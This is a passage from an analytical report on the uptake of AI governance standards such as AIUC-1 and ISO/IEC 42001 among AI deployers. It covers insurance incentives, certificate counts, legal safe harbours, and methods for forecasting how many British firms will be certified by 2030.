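The most direct attempt to link insurance to an AI standard is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make firms take certain steps to get certified. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls for AI agents, including some for security, reliability and data. An auditor reviews the firm each year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter.

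At least four companies hold AIUC-1 certification, according to company announcements. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says in Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* that its certification allowed insurers to offer it AI-specific cover. The others are Fieldguide (2026), BlackLine and KPMG (2026). Fieldguide sells AI software to auditors. BlackLine sells software to finance departments, and CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported its certification in November. KPMG obtained certification for an AI platform it had developed itself, after more than 900 technical tests.

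Three of the four certificate holders are clearly vendors. KPMG is the closest to a deployer, but it built the certified platform and is one of the world's largest professional firms. None resembles a small practice that connects someone else's model to its client files. Other companies certainly hold the certificate, and a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now lets some of them display it. The registry will not give a full count, because a company must already be listed there and choose to add the mark.

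AIUC-1 may reach small deployers mainly through their suppliers. AIUC offers liability cover for AI vendors and their customers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The accountancy practice could therefore buy a certified assistant, perhaps with some insurance, without adopting any standard itself. The practice would then be protected against some of the supplier's mistakes, but the auditor would not have checked which files the practice lets the assistant open. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, AIUC says that assessing only the underlying model cannot show whether a particular deployment is under control.

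The arrangement also has a conflict of interest. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than other insurers.

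In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, joined AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on suppliers' security controls. Its involvement could make buyers and insurers take the certificate more seriously, but it is too early to see any effect on uptake.

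### Why thin loss data limits prices

Suppose an AI insurer covers 100 certified firms, and each would have a 1% chance of a claim in a year if certification had no effect. The chance of no claims that year would then be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so a first year without claims would be only weak evidence that certification reduces them. The insurer would need about 300 certified firms without a claim in a year to conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that their claim rate was below 1%.

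Setting a discount requires much more data, because the insurer has to compare certified firms with others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that certification halves a 1% claim rate, it would need a year of claims data on about 4,700 firms in each group. Cyber Essentials has enough certified firms for this, but AIUC-1 probably does not.

These calculations also assume that one firm's claim is unrelated to another's. Suppose instead that 1,000 insured firms all use the same model, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes a claim at every one of them. The average is ten claims a year, the same as if each firm had a separate 1% chance of a claim. But the insurer has a 90% chance of seeing no claims for ten years, and could then face 1,000 at once. Those years without claims would make the risk look much smaller than it is. An insurer that worries about this will probably cap its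 cover, whether or not the firms are certified.

Past insurance claims may also be a poor guide to new systems. In its consultation response, AIUC lists changes to the model, its instructions or its access to tools among the reasons to reassess a deployment, and suppliers often make such changes. AIUC also asks for a common minimum set of categories for AI incidents and near misses, so that insurers could combine their records, though firms would still have to report what went wrong.

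Insurers need far less data to ask firms about AI than to set a discount, so small deployers will probably see questions about AI on their professional indemnity forms before an insurer offers them a discount for a certificate. An accountant might have to say whether someone checks an AI assistant's answers, and could truthfully say yes without following any published standard. Firms would be more likely to get certified if insurers named ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 on those forms and refused to cover firms that had neither.

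## What AI deployers have adopted so far, and how AI standards differ from security standards

Customers, funders and insurers rarely ask small firms to follow an AI standard, and few small firms seem to have adopted one. About a quarter of British businesses that use or are considering AI say they have some security practices for it. Far fewer organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. There were probably only hundreds of holders worldwide in early 2026, and most known holders sell AI or advice about it.

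### What firms say they know and do

DSIT added a section on AI to its Breaches Survey in autumn 2025. The survey found that 21% of British businesses had adopted some AI tools, rising to 39% of medium firms and 45% of large ones. Another 4% of businesses were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it.

Across those three groups, 24% said they had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no plans. The 24% equals about 7% of all British businesses, or roughly 105,000 firms. Firms that are only considering AI have less need for such practices, so the share among actual users could be higher, at 35% if every firm with practices already used AI.

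These answers are self-reported, and the question was broad. A firm that tells its staff not to paste client data into a chatbot could truthfully say yes. The question also covered only security, so the accountancy practice could say yes even if nobody checks its assistant's tax advice. If every firm with plans carried them out, the share with practices would have reached 62% by late 2026. It has probably risen by less, since firms can report plans they never carry out. DSIT can check by repeating the question.

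There is less evidence on whether firms know the AI standards exist. DSIT's summary of the government initiatives that businesses recognise doesn't mention DSIT's own AI code. An interviewee at a large travel company said "the government needs to establish a standard [AI] framework" at least six months after DSIT had published the code. The interviewee may have wanted something stricter, or may not have heard of the code.

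Gradient Flow, which publishes an AI newsletter, surveyed 351 people between February and May 2025. Small companies reported 14% familiarity with most of the major standards, and 30% of all respondents named NIST's framework. Both figures are weak evidence about ordinary small firms. Only about 112 respondents worked in small companies, defined as those with up to 500 employees, so the 14% represents around 15 people. Gradient Flow also recruited partly through its own newsletter and that of the survey's sponsor, Pacific AI, and these readers are probably more interested in AI than most managers. Nine in ten respondents worked for organisations with operations in the United States.

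More small companies in that survey had rules for AI than knew the standards. Of the small companies, 55% had a policy on AI use and 36% had given someone responsibility for governing it. A firm can evidently write its own policy without consulting a published standard. But the answers about practice vary a lot with the wording of the question. Of all respondents, 65% said their organisation trained staff in safe AI use every year, while only 22% reported regular AI literacy training when asked a different question. Gradient Flow also gives two figures for the share of small companies that monitor their AI systems, 9% and 29%, so neither is a reliable baseline.

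The Australian Government's *Responsible AI practices* dashboard takes a more useful approach by tracking which practices small and medium-sized businesses use and where gaps may remain. A firm can report that it tests its AI system without knowing that any guidance recommends it. Learning how much testing firms do would still require inspecting a sample of them.

### How many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist

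Nobody publishes a reliable total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, although certificates are normally the easiest form of adoption to count. According to GlobalSTD's summary, the ISO Survey for 2024 covers 16 standards but not this one. Public registers are little help either. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that the global certificate database does not let users list certificates by certification body. The consultancy also searched 9,278 records in UKAS's register and found no mention of the standard, although UKAS had accredited a body to certify against it.

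The available estimates come from companies that sell related services. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number of certificate holders worldwide at fewer than 500 in early 2026 but gave no source. NovelVista, a training company, gives about 350 and calls this an industry estimate. Both figures could come from the same guess. BSI (2026) issues the certificates and would presumably like to report a large number, but it wrote in April that only a small number of organisations had one.

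Counting the certification bodies gives a rough check on the estimates. Ten accreditation bodies outside Britain had granted 47 accreditations for the standard by March 2026, according to *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (郡司, 2026), a lecture by an assessor at Japan's accreditation body for these systems. Some certification bodies hold more than one accreditation. A total of 500 certificates would average about ten per accreditation, which seems plausible for a new scheme. But an average of 20 would imply nearly 1,000 certificates, so the estimates could easily be half the true number.

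Even if there were 1,000 certificates worldwide and British businesses held all of them, there would be only one for every 300 British businesses that use AI.

### Who holds them

A sample of 23 certificate holders gives some idea of who gets certified. It combines 13 examples from 郡司, three from the think tank CEPA (OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM), and seven from company announcements and certificates.

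| What the holder mainly does | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sells AI systems, or products that include AI | 14 | Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, LG Electronics |
| Sells IT services or consulting | 7 | Infosys, KPMG Canada, EY Advisory in Italy |
| Mainly uses AI in its own work | 2 | IQ-EQ, Auditdata |

A few of these could go in a different row. Samsung SDS, for example, sells both AI products and IT services. EY Advisory's certificate, issued by ACM Cert (2026), covers everything from designing AI systems to using them.

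Consultancies have an extra reason to certify, because the experience helps them sell advice. KPMG (2026) says its Canadian firm gained practical insights it can share with clients facing the same questions. Consulting fees can therefore cover the cost of a certificate even if no client requires one.

The two firms in the last row have certificates closer to what most deployers would need. IQ-EQ (2025), which provides services to investors, mentioned the safe adoption of AI across its global operations when it announced its certificate. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, has a certificate that covers using AI in consulting, in internal processes and to support software development, with no mention of the AI features of any product. But IQ-EQ is an international group and Auditdata develops software, so both probably have more technical staff than an accountancy practice.

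If the sample were random, two in 23 would mean that between 1% and 28% of certificate holders mainly use AI themselves. The sample probably understates their share, because vendors gain more from announcing a certificate and are easier to find. However, the accounting firm BDO also reports in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally, as the ISO 14001 evidence would suggest.

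A vendor's certificate may also cover only some of its products. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024 covered four named AI services, so a customer who sees the logo would need to check that the service it uses is among them.

### ISO/IEC 27001 at the same age

ISO/IEC 27001 had 9,246 certificates worldwide at the end of 2008, three years after publication. ISO/IEC 42001 will be three years old in December 2026 and almost certainly has far fewer. But many early ISO/IEC 27001 holders had switched from an older British standard, BS 7799, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no predecessor.

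Japan is a fairer comparison because its count starts when its information-security scheme officially launched in April 2002, before ISO/IEC 27001 existed. ISMS-AC (2026), the accreditation body that now runs the scheme, reports the number of certified organisations at the end of each financial year.

| Date | Years since launch | Certified organisations | Increase over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
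| March 2003 | 1 | 144 | |
| March 2004 | 2 | 423 | 279 |
| March 2006 | 4 | 1,583 | 731 |
| March 2012 | 10 | 4,030 | 247 |
| March 2026 | 24 | 8,470 | 418 |

Japan began accrediting certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 in July 2025 and approved the first two in January 2026. In March 2026, eight months after accreditation opened and 27 months after the standard was published, 郡司 said only that several Japanese organisations were certified. Measured from either date, AI certification has started much more slowly than security certification did.

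Part of the gap exists because accredited certification bodies arrived late. According to Tesseract Academy, the American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, to the certifier Schellman, in September 2024. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for organisations that certify AI management systems, followed in July 2025. ISO explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to assess these systems. Certifiers could sell certificates before then, but buyers had less reason to trust them. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications, notes that evidence of adoption is thin because accredited certification is so recent. A forecaster could reasonably treat the standard as two years old in late 2026 instead of three.

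Lack of accreditation cannot fully explain why ISO/IEC 42001 has so few certificates. Britain's Cyber Essentials had 405 certificates after nine months, about as many as these estimates give for ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide after two years. Cyber Essentials is far cheaper, so the comparison reflects the effect of cost more than how much firms care about AI.

The Japanese record also shows that growth can be slow in the long run. The largest yearly increase came in the scheme's fourth year, when a new privacy law had just taken full effect, and the total took 13 years to double from its March 2013 level. After 24 years, the number of certificates equals about 0.25% of the number of small and medium-sized enterprises in Japan, and large companies hold some of those certificates. Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore realistically start fast and then grow slowly for two decades, or start slowly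 and never speed up.

None of these counts is broken down by firm size, so it is not yet possible to test whether large firms lead small ones by the same margin in adopting AI standards as in adopting security standards. Until it is, forecasts have to rely on reasoning about how the two kinds of standard differ.

### Controls that are harder to pin down

Cyber Essentials tells a firm to install security updates within 14 days, and an assessor can check whether it did. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives and asks for an assessment of how an AI system could affect people where the potential impact is high. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, notes that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures and no risk score. The accountancy practice would therefore have to set its own limit on how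 often its assistant may be wrong about tax.

A small firm would also have to buy the standard to see exactly what it requires. When Tesseract Academy checked secondary sources for the number of controls under each objective, the sources disagreed.

This uncertainty makes it harder for a firm without specialists to start, which should lower uptake. Once a firm has decided to seek a certificate, however, vague controls could make it easier to get one. A loosely worded control is easier to satisfy on paper than a 14-day limit because the firm has more freedom to define success. Vague controls are therefore likely to reduce what firms do in practice more than they reduce certification. CEPA similarly notes that the large vendors' certificates confirm that they have a process for managing risk, but do not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate.

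This difference from ISO/IEC 27001 is smaller, because that standard also lets firms choose their controls. Auditors and consultants have had two decades to agree on which choices are sensible, and they may come to agree on AI controls too.

### Relying on the model's maker

A deployer usually cannot see how a supplier trained its model and may not know when the supplier changes it, whereas a firm that installs a firewall can see its settings. Some of the information that an auditor of a deployer wants will therefore have to come from the supplier. ISO/IEC 42001 distinguishes between organisations that produce AI systems, those that provide them and those that use them as customers, so a deployer is responsible for managing its own use of a system but not for how the model was trained.

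Certified suppliers can make that easier, because customers can reuse parts of the documents a model's maker prepared for its own audit. AWS says its certification gives customers further assurance and helps them build AI applications responsibly.

The same assurance could lead customers to cite a supplier's certificate instead of getting their own, as many German firms did with ISO/IEC 27001. Customers are probably more tempted to do this with AI, because a few suppliers serve very many deployers and several of those suppliers are already certified.

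On balance, dependence on suppliers probably makes deployers less likely to get certified. Its effect on deployers' practices is less clear, because suppliers can build in only some of the safeguards.

### Standards that date quickly

Firms that let their Cyber Essentials certification lapse often complained about changing controls. AI has changed much faster than office networks did. Australia has already revised its AI guidance, and NIST is revising its own.

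Frequent revision drives some certified firms away and gives others a reason to wait. The effect should be strongest for detailed guidance, such as advice on protecting a particular kind of model. A management-system standard is less affected because it tells a firm to assess its risks without listing them all. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a certified organisation that uses an AI agent must at least have written in its risk assessment that the system takes actions.

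The general wording of ISO/IEC 42001 makes it hard for beginners, but also helps it last. A firm that adds an agent to its operations has to update its risk assessment but can keep its certificate. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, and a new edition would still cause some firms to drop out, as probably happened with ISO 9001 after 2015.

### Several standards at once

A deployer that wants to follow a standard has to choose among ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework, the British code and the European standard based on it, and private schemes such as AIUC-1. In July 2026 the European standards bodies added another, on how providers of high-risk AI systems should organise their quality controls under the EU's AI Act.

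That new standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but CEPA warns that the two are not interchangeable. Once the European Commission formally recognises the European standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 carries no such presumption, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a firm with a certified system will have done much of the compliance work. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, which large ones can afford more easily than small ones.

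Some vendors' advice makes choosing a standard harder. ISMS.online calls ISO/IEC 42001 the leading candidate for showing conformity with the Act. A small company that believes this could pay for a certificate and later find that it also needs to follow another standard.

Tables that match one standard's requirements to another's can save some of the duplicated work. NIST publishes one with 281 links between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy found that the links lead to the ISO standard's main clauses and guidance notes, but never to the 38 controls that a firm must go through in its declaration to the auditor. The notes have the same numbering as the controls, so going from one to the other is usually easy, but a firm has to know that it needs to. NIST also based the table on the final draft of the ISO standard, not the published edition.

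With so many standards to choose from, a small firm can reasonably wait. If it expects one to become dominant within two years, waiting until then lets it avoid paying for the wrong one. Competition among standards should therefore delay adoption of each one more than it reduces eventual total adoption. Security buyers have also dealt with several rival standards for years, so forecasters should adjust only modestly for this competition.

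### AI use that the employer does not know about

An employee can open a chatbot in a browser and paste in a customer list without asking anyone. TIMEWELL, a Japanese consultancy, notes that ISO/IEC 27001 has relevant controls on acceptable use and data leakage but does not specify how to prevent this. Staff have long used unapproved online services, but AI probably makes the problem more common because one free tool can help with almost any office task.

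Hidden AI use makes uptake of a standard look higher than it is. In the Breaches Survey, 45% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If staff at one in five of these firms use it anyway, the share of British businesses using AI would be 30% instead of 21%, and a standard that appeared to cover 10% of those businesses would cover only 7%.

Staff use of AI that managers don't know about also affects firms that do adopt a standard. A manager who doesn't know about an AI tool will leave it out of the risk assessment, and the auditor may not discover it either. The firm would then have obtained its certificate in good faith, but the assessment behind it would be incomplete. But discovering that staff have uploaded client data could also lead a firm to write its first AI policy. That policy would count as practice, though the firm would still be far from certification.

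### The head start for firms with ISO/IEC 27001

The template that ISO/IEC 42001 shares with ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation build the AI requirements into its existing management system, according to *Circolare tecnica DC 08 2026* (2026), a notice from Accredia, Italy's accreditation body. A certified firm already knows how to run internal audits and management reviews, so it mainly has to add the parts specific to AI.

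Known holders fit this pattern. IQ-EQ had certificates for information security and IT services before it got one for AI, and the analytics company Sisense already had ISO/IEC 27001. Sekuro, whose certification BSI announced, is a cyber security consultancy. Of the differences between AI and security standards, this one most clearly raises the likelihood of adoption, and it had no equivalent when ISO/IEC 27001 was new to most firms.

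The effect could be large relative to today's numbers. There were 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates worldwide in 2024. If the holders of one in ten of these certificates added ISO/IEC 42001, there would be about 9,700 AI certificates, slightly more than ISO/IEC 27001 had after three years.

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption and could be far off, because uptake of other standards built on the same template varies widely. In 2024, the standard for IT service management had 27,332 certificates, or 28% of the ISO/IEC 27001 total, while the standard for business continuity had 5% of that total. A shared template makes a second certificate cheaper, but firms still need a reason to get one.

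Most small deployers would not benefit from this head start. Certified firms are disproportionately large or in technology, and the accountancy practice has no management system to extend. Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore grow quite fast at first while staying close to zero among small firms that only use AI.

### What the law offers firms that follow a standard

A law can reward firms for following a voluntary standard by giving them legal protection. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since repealed and replaced, would have required deployers to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a deployer could have demonstrated that care with a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would also have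 qualified, according to LawFuel.

Colorado repealed the Act before those duties took effect, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). The new law removes the duty of care, the required risk-management programme and the defences (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). It instead gives firms accused of a violation 60 days to fix it (Byte Back, 2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). A Colorado firm that adopted NIST's framework mainly for legal protection has lost that reason to keep it.

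Texas has a defence in force, but following a recognised framework may not be enough to qualify for it. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) protects a defendant who "discovers a violation" through one of several routes. One route is an internal review, and substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework, or with another recognised framework seems to be a condition of that route. On this reading, a firm that follows NIST's guidance but learns of the violation from the state's lawyers is not protected. DLA Piper (2025) instead presents substantial compliance as a safe harbour in its own right. The drafting is awkward enough that a court could accept either reading.

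The defence is worth little to most deployers on either reading. The law's bans apply to private firms only where they intend something harmful, such as unlawful discrimination, so a firm whose assistant gives bad tax advice by accident has not broken them. Only the attorney general can bring a case, with a narrow exception for licensing agencies, and firms first get 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties for a violation that cannot be fixed run from $80,000 to $200,000. If a firm had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of facing the maximum penalty, a defence that always worked would be worth $200 a year. That might justify reading the free guidance, but it would not cover an auditor's fee, and the Texas law does not require a certificate.

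The EU's AI Act creates a stronger incentive, but later than many firms expected. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Firms that were preparing for the original date can now put off the expense, which probably lowers uptake in 2026 and 2027. Uptake of AI standards could jump around the new dates, because adoption of vulnerability disclosure policies rose most sharply in the year the British law took effect. CMMC's history suggests that many firms will wait to see whether the EU moves the dates again.

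Even then, the Act will put little direct pressure on small deployers to certify. The accountancy practice's tax assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. A 30-person recruitment agency that uses AI to rank applicants would have duties, including human oversight and keeping the system's logs. But the new European standard is for companies that provide such systems, and the agency can meet its duties without any certificate.

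## Calculating a forecast for AI deployers

About 300 British firms that use AI will probably hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the end of 2030, out of perhaps 850,000 that could. The true number could easily be as low as 50 or as high as 1,800. Most of that uncertainty comes from choosing which earlier standard to compare with, because security standards of the same age have had very different numbers of adopters.

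### The formula

The outcome here is a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the population is British businesses that have employees and use AI, and the date is 31 December 2030, when the standard will be seven years old. The forecaster picks an earlier standard as the reference class and finds its uptake in each size band at the same age. The next steps are to adjust for the differences between AI and security, add the effect of any new requirement or subsidy, and give a range. As a formula,

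certified deployers = sum over size bands of N × a × c(t) × k.

N is the number of firms in the band, a is the share of them that use AI, c(t) is the reference standard's uptake rate t years after its launch, and k is the adjustment for AI. A k of 1 means deployers are as likely to adopt the AI standard as firms were to adopt the reference standard, and a k of 0.5 means they are half as likely.

### A worked example with Cyber Essentials

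Cyber Essentials has the best data by firm size, and its latest figures are for its twelfth year. ISO/IEC 42001 will reach the same point in December 2035.

DSIT found that 39% of medium firms and 45% of large ones had adopted some AI tools by autumn 2025. ONS, Britain's statistics office, reported 28% for micro firms in June 2026 and 35% for all firms with 10 or more employees. The 35% figure implies about 34% for small firms, since medium and large ones use AI more. The firm counts and uptake rates come from CyberSmart, and k is 1.

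| Size band | Firms (N) | Share using AI (a) | Uptake at 12 years (c) | Certified deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1,150,875 | 28% | 1.4% | 4,640 |
| Small | 220,085 | 34% | 7.4% | 5,520 |
| Medium | 38,435 | 39% | 23.8% | 3,570 |
| Large | 8,335 | 45% | 51.6% | 1,940 |
| All | 1,417,730 | 29% | 3.3% | 15,670 |

On these figures, the total is 3.8% of the roughly 416,000 firms that use AI. Medium and large firms make up 5% of the firms that use AI but 35% of those that are certified.

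N × c is the number of certificates in each band, so any error in a directly affects the total. Survey estimates of a vary widely. *AI Adoption Research*, a British government study, found that 16% of businesses use AI. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* gives 54%, from a 2026 survey by the British Chambers of Commerce. ONS also cites a survey of senior executives that found 71%. Applying 16%, 54% or 71% to every size band would give a total of 7,400, 25,000 or 32,800, respectively.

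ONS attributes part of the spread to the survey question, since asking executives whether their firm uses any AI gives higher figures than asking about use by workers or in particular business functions. The spread affects the uptake rate much less than the count. The rate would be 3.3% in all three cases, because a larger a adds certified firms and deployers in the same proportion. A forecaster who must publish a single number should therefore probably publish a rate.

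AI use is also growing quickly. In ONS's survey, the share of firms with 10 or more employees that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. Bennett School (2026), a policy research centre at Cambridge, found that large firms' lead over small ones in AI use grew between 2023 and 2025. The number of certified deployers could therefore rise for years even if the uptake rate doesn't change.

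But newer users may have less reason to certify. Only 10% of AI-using firms with 10 or more employees told the ONS that they use AI extensively. A firm that uses a chatbot to edit emails is unlikely to pay an auditor, so *k* could fall as *a* rises.

### If AI users certify more than other firms

AI users probably hold Cyber Essentials more often than other firms of their size, though the example assumes equal rates. ONS found that 58% of information and communication firms use AI, compared with 13% in construction, and technology firms are also keen to get certified. Earlier ONS work found that better-managed firms were more likely to adopt AI.

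Let R be the uptake rate among AI users divided by the rate among non-users in the same band. The rate among AI users is then

R × c ÷ (a × R + 1 − a).

If R is 2, the rate for medium firms rises from 23.8% to 34.3%, and the number of certified deployers in that band from 3,570 to about 5,130. The total for all bands rises from 15,670 to about 23,300. Nobody seems to have measured R for any security standard. DSIT could estimate it from its existing survey, which asks the same firms about both AI and Cyber Essentials.

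### If ISO/IEC 27001 is the reference

ISO/IEC 27001 is a closer match than Cyber Essentials, and using it as the reference changes the forecast much more. *Forecasting the diffusion of ISO/IEC 27001* (Podrecca and Sartor, 2023) lists 4,503 British certificates for 2017, when that standard was twelve years old. Cyber Essentials had 46,245 at the same age.

The ISO figure is not split by firm size, so the formula has to treat all firms as one band. If 45% of certificate holders use AI, the result is about 2,000 certified deployers, or 0.5% of the total. Even if every holder used AI, the result would be 4,503, less than a third of the Cyber Essentials estimate. Switching between these two reasonable reference standards could therefore change the forecast more than refining a and R.

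### Testing the method on Cyber Essentials

One test is to forecast a figure that is already known. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 had assumed that uptake would grow by the same proportion over the next year as it had over the previous one.

| Size band | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Forecast for June 2026 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 0.99% | 1.17% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
| Small | 5.21% | 6.18% | 7.33% | 7.38% |
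| Medium | 17.62% | 20.22% | 23.20% | 23.81% |
| Large | 40.39% | 45.59% | 51.46% | 51.61% |

All four forecasts were too low, by at most 4% of the actual figure. They were much more accurate than assuming no change, which would have missed the small-firm rate by 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.05.

This test was easy, though, because renewals made up 73% of the final year's certificates, so most of the total could be predicted from the previous year's count. Assuming proportional growth also stops working eventually, since at the same pace more than 100% of large firms would hold a certificate by June 2032.

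A longer gap produces a larger error. Certificates grew from 24,300 in calendar 2022 to 32,933 in the year to June 2024. Forecasting two more years at that rate would have given about 49,400, which is 7% more than the actual number, 46,245.

Cyber Essentials' growth in its first years would have been useless for forecasting. If the number of certificates issued had kept growing as fast as it did between June 2014 and January 2017, certification bodies would have issued nearly 800 million in June 2026 alone. ISO/IEC 42001 is now about as old as Cyber Essentials was in January 2017, so its recent growth rate is of little use for a forecast to 2030.

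### Predicting one standard from another

Forecasting adoption of an AI standard from adoption of a security standard is a different and harder task. The closest available test is to predict adoption of one established standard from that of another at the same age. Podrecca and Sartor give figures for three ISO standards fifteen years after each began. The other two comparisons in the table use counts from GlobalSTD, ISO, CyberSmart, and Podrecca and Sartor.

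| Standard to predict | Reference standard | Age | Prediction | Actual | Prediction ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, worldwide | ISO 14001 | 15 | 245,000 | 85,000 | 2.9 |
| ISO/IEC 27001, worldwide | ISO 9001 | 15 | 560,000 | 85,000 | 6.6 |
| Business continuity, worldwide | ISO/IEC 27001 | 12 | 33,290 | 4,595 | 7.2 |
| ISO/IEC 27001, Britain | Cyber Essentials | 12 | 46,245 | 4,503 | 10.3 |

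(The 33,290 is from one year earlier, when ISO/IEC 27001 was eleven. The last row is a comparison that no forecaster could have made at the time, because Cyber Essentials is the newer scheme.)

The typical error (geometric mean) is a factor of six. The errors in the first two rows may be larger than shown, because the 2020 figure of 85,000 certificates may be too high. ISO counted only 71,549 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2022, so the 85,000 looks like a count of certified sites.

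All four predictions are too high because each reference standard is more popular than the one it is used to predict. Swapping the standards in each pair would make the predictions too low by the same factors. In practice, though, forecasters are more likely to overestimate, because the standards with good records tend to be the ones that succeeded.

Four comparisons are a small sample, and two of them share an outcome, but they are better evidence of the likely error than the one-year test. They fall far short of supporting a claim that a forecast for ISO/IEC 42001 is accurate to within 20%.

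### Why early curves mislead

A forecaster could avoid choosing a reference standard by fitting an S-curve to the AI certificates themselves. The record of early fits is poor.

Franceschini, Galetto and Giannì (2004), in *A new forecasting model for the diffusion of ISO 9000 standard certifications*, fitted a logistic curve to Italian certificates from 1991 to 2001. The curve followed the data very closely and implied that certificates would level off at about 13% of Italian corporations, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.7% to 13.5%. That is about 65,000 certificates, based on the number of corporations in 2001.

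Italy had 130,066 in December 2009, according to Sampaio and Saraiva (2011). Growth in the number of corporations, which had been about 5% a year, could explain part of the gap. If that growth continued, the 2009 count was about 18% of corporations, still well above the forecast of 12.9% and its upper limit of 13.3%. The confidence interval was narrow because the curve fitted the past data well, and it did not account for the possibility that the curve was the wrong one.

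Forecasts of smartphone sales have shown a similar error. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021) fitted worldwide sales to the Bass model, an S-curve that treats outside influence and imitation separately. With a fixed market size, the model predicted that the market would saturate right after the last data point, though the data showed no sign of this. Versions with a growing market predicted better. The number of firms that use AI is also growing, so a fixed ceiling would be a bad assumption when forecasting AI certificates.

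In a Bass model, early growth looks almost the same whether the final market is large or small, because the market is still far from saturated. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that any unbiased estimate of K, the number of firms that will eventually adopt, needs at least on the order of K^(2/3) adopters before its error falls below K itself. That is about 100 adopters if K is 1,000 and about 630 if K is 15,670.

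These numbers are rough because the proof shows how fast the requirement grows but leaves out a constant. Baek and colleagues also expressed the result in terms of time. When firms adopt mostly by imitating each other, nobody can estimate the final total until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adopters. Real data on Amazon products and COVID-19 infections followed the same pattern. If new AI certificates peak in the standard's twelfth year, the two-thirds point comes at the end of 2031, after the date of this forecast.

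The proof covers estimates that use only the adoption data. Baek and colleagues found that the uncertainty came almost entirely from the size of the market, while the rate of imitation was easy to learn. A reference class can avoid the limit because it provides outside information about market size. The size it suggests may be wrong by a factor of six, but the early data alone could not rule out much larger errors.

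*Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) also warns that every method of estimating a Bass model is unreliable when there are few observations. It uses Bayesian updating, in which the forecaster starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as data arrive. For ISO/IEC 42001, the starting range would come from older standards, and each yearly certificate count would shift it. A first reliable count of 5,000 worldwide should change the forecast substantially, because current estimates are 1,000 or fewer.

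Modelling how adopters decide can also improve a forecast. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared several forecasts of how many households would install solar panels. The Bass model, fitted before growth had taken an S-shape, missed later adoption by 47% on average. A model in which households look ahead and choose when to buy missed by 16%, but a simpler one in which they weigh only the immediate value of buying missed by 43%.

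That last result is a reason to be cautious about the yearly cost comparison used for the accountancy practice, which also ignores the option to wait. Defence contractors that put off CMMC certification saved a lot of money when the government suspended the requirement. A deployer that expects a cheaper AI standard, or expects one of the existing standards to become dominant, may wait even if certifying would already pay.

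### Published forecasts

No one seems to have published a forecast of how many deployers of each size will hold an AI certificate. Most existing predictions come from companies and groups with a stake in certification.

*Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes*, by the audit firm A-LIGN, predicts that buyers will treat the standard as a basic expectation within two years. Its main evidence is that sales teams are hearing more questions about AI, but firms may only need to answer these on a form. It also relies on the EU's duties for high-risk AI starting in 2026, but the EU has since postponed them.

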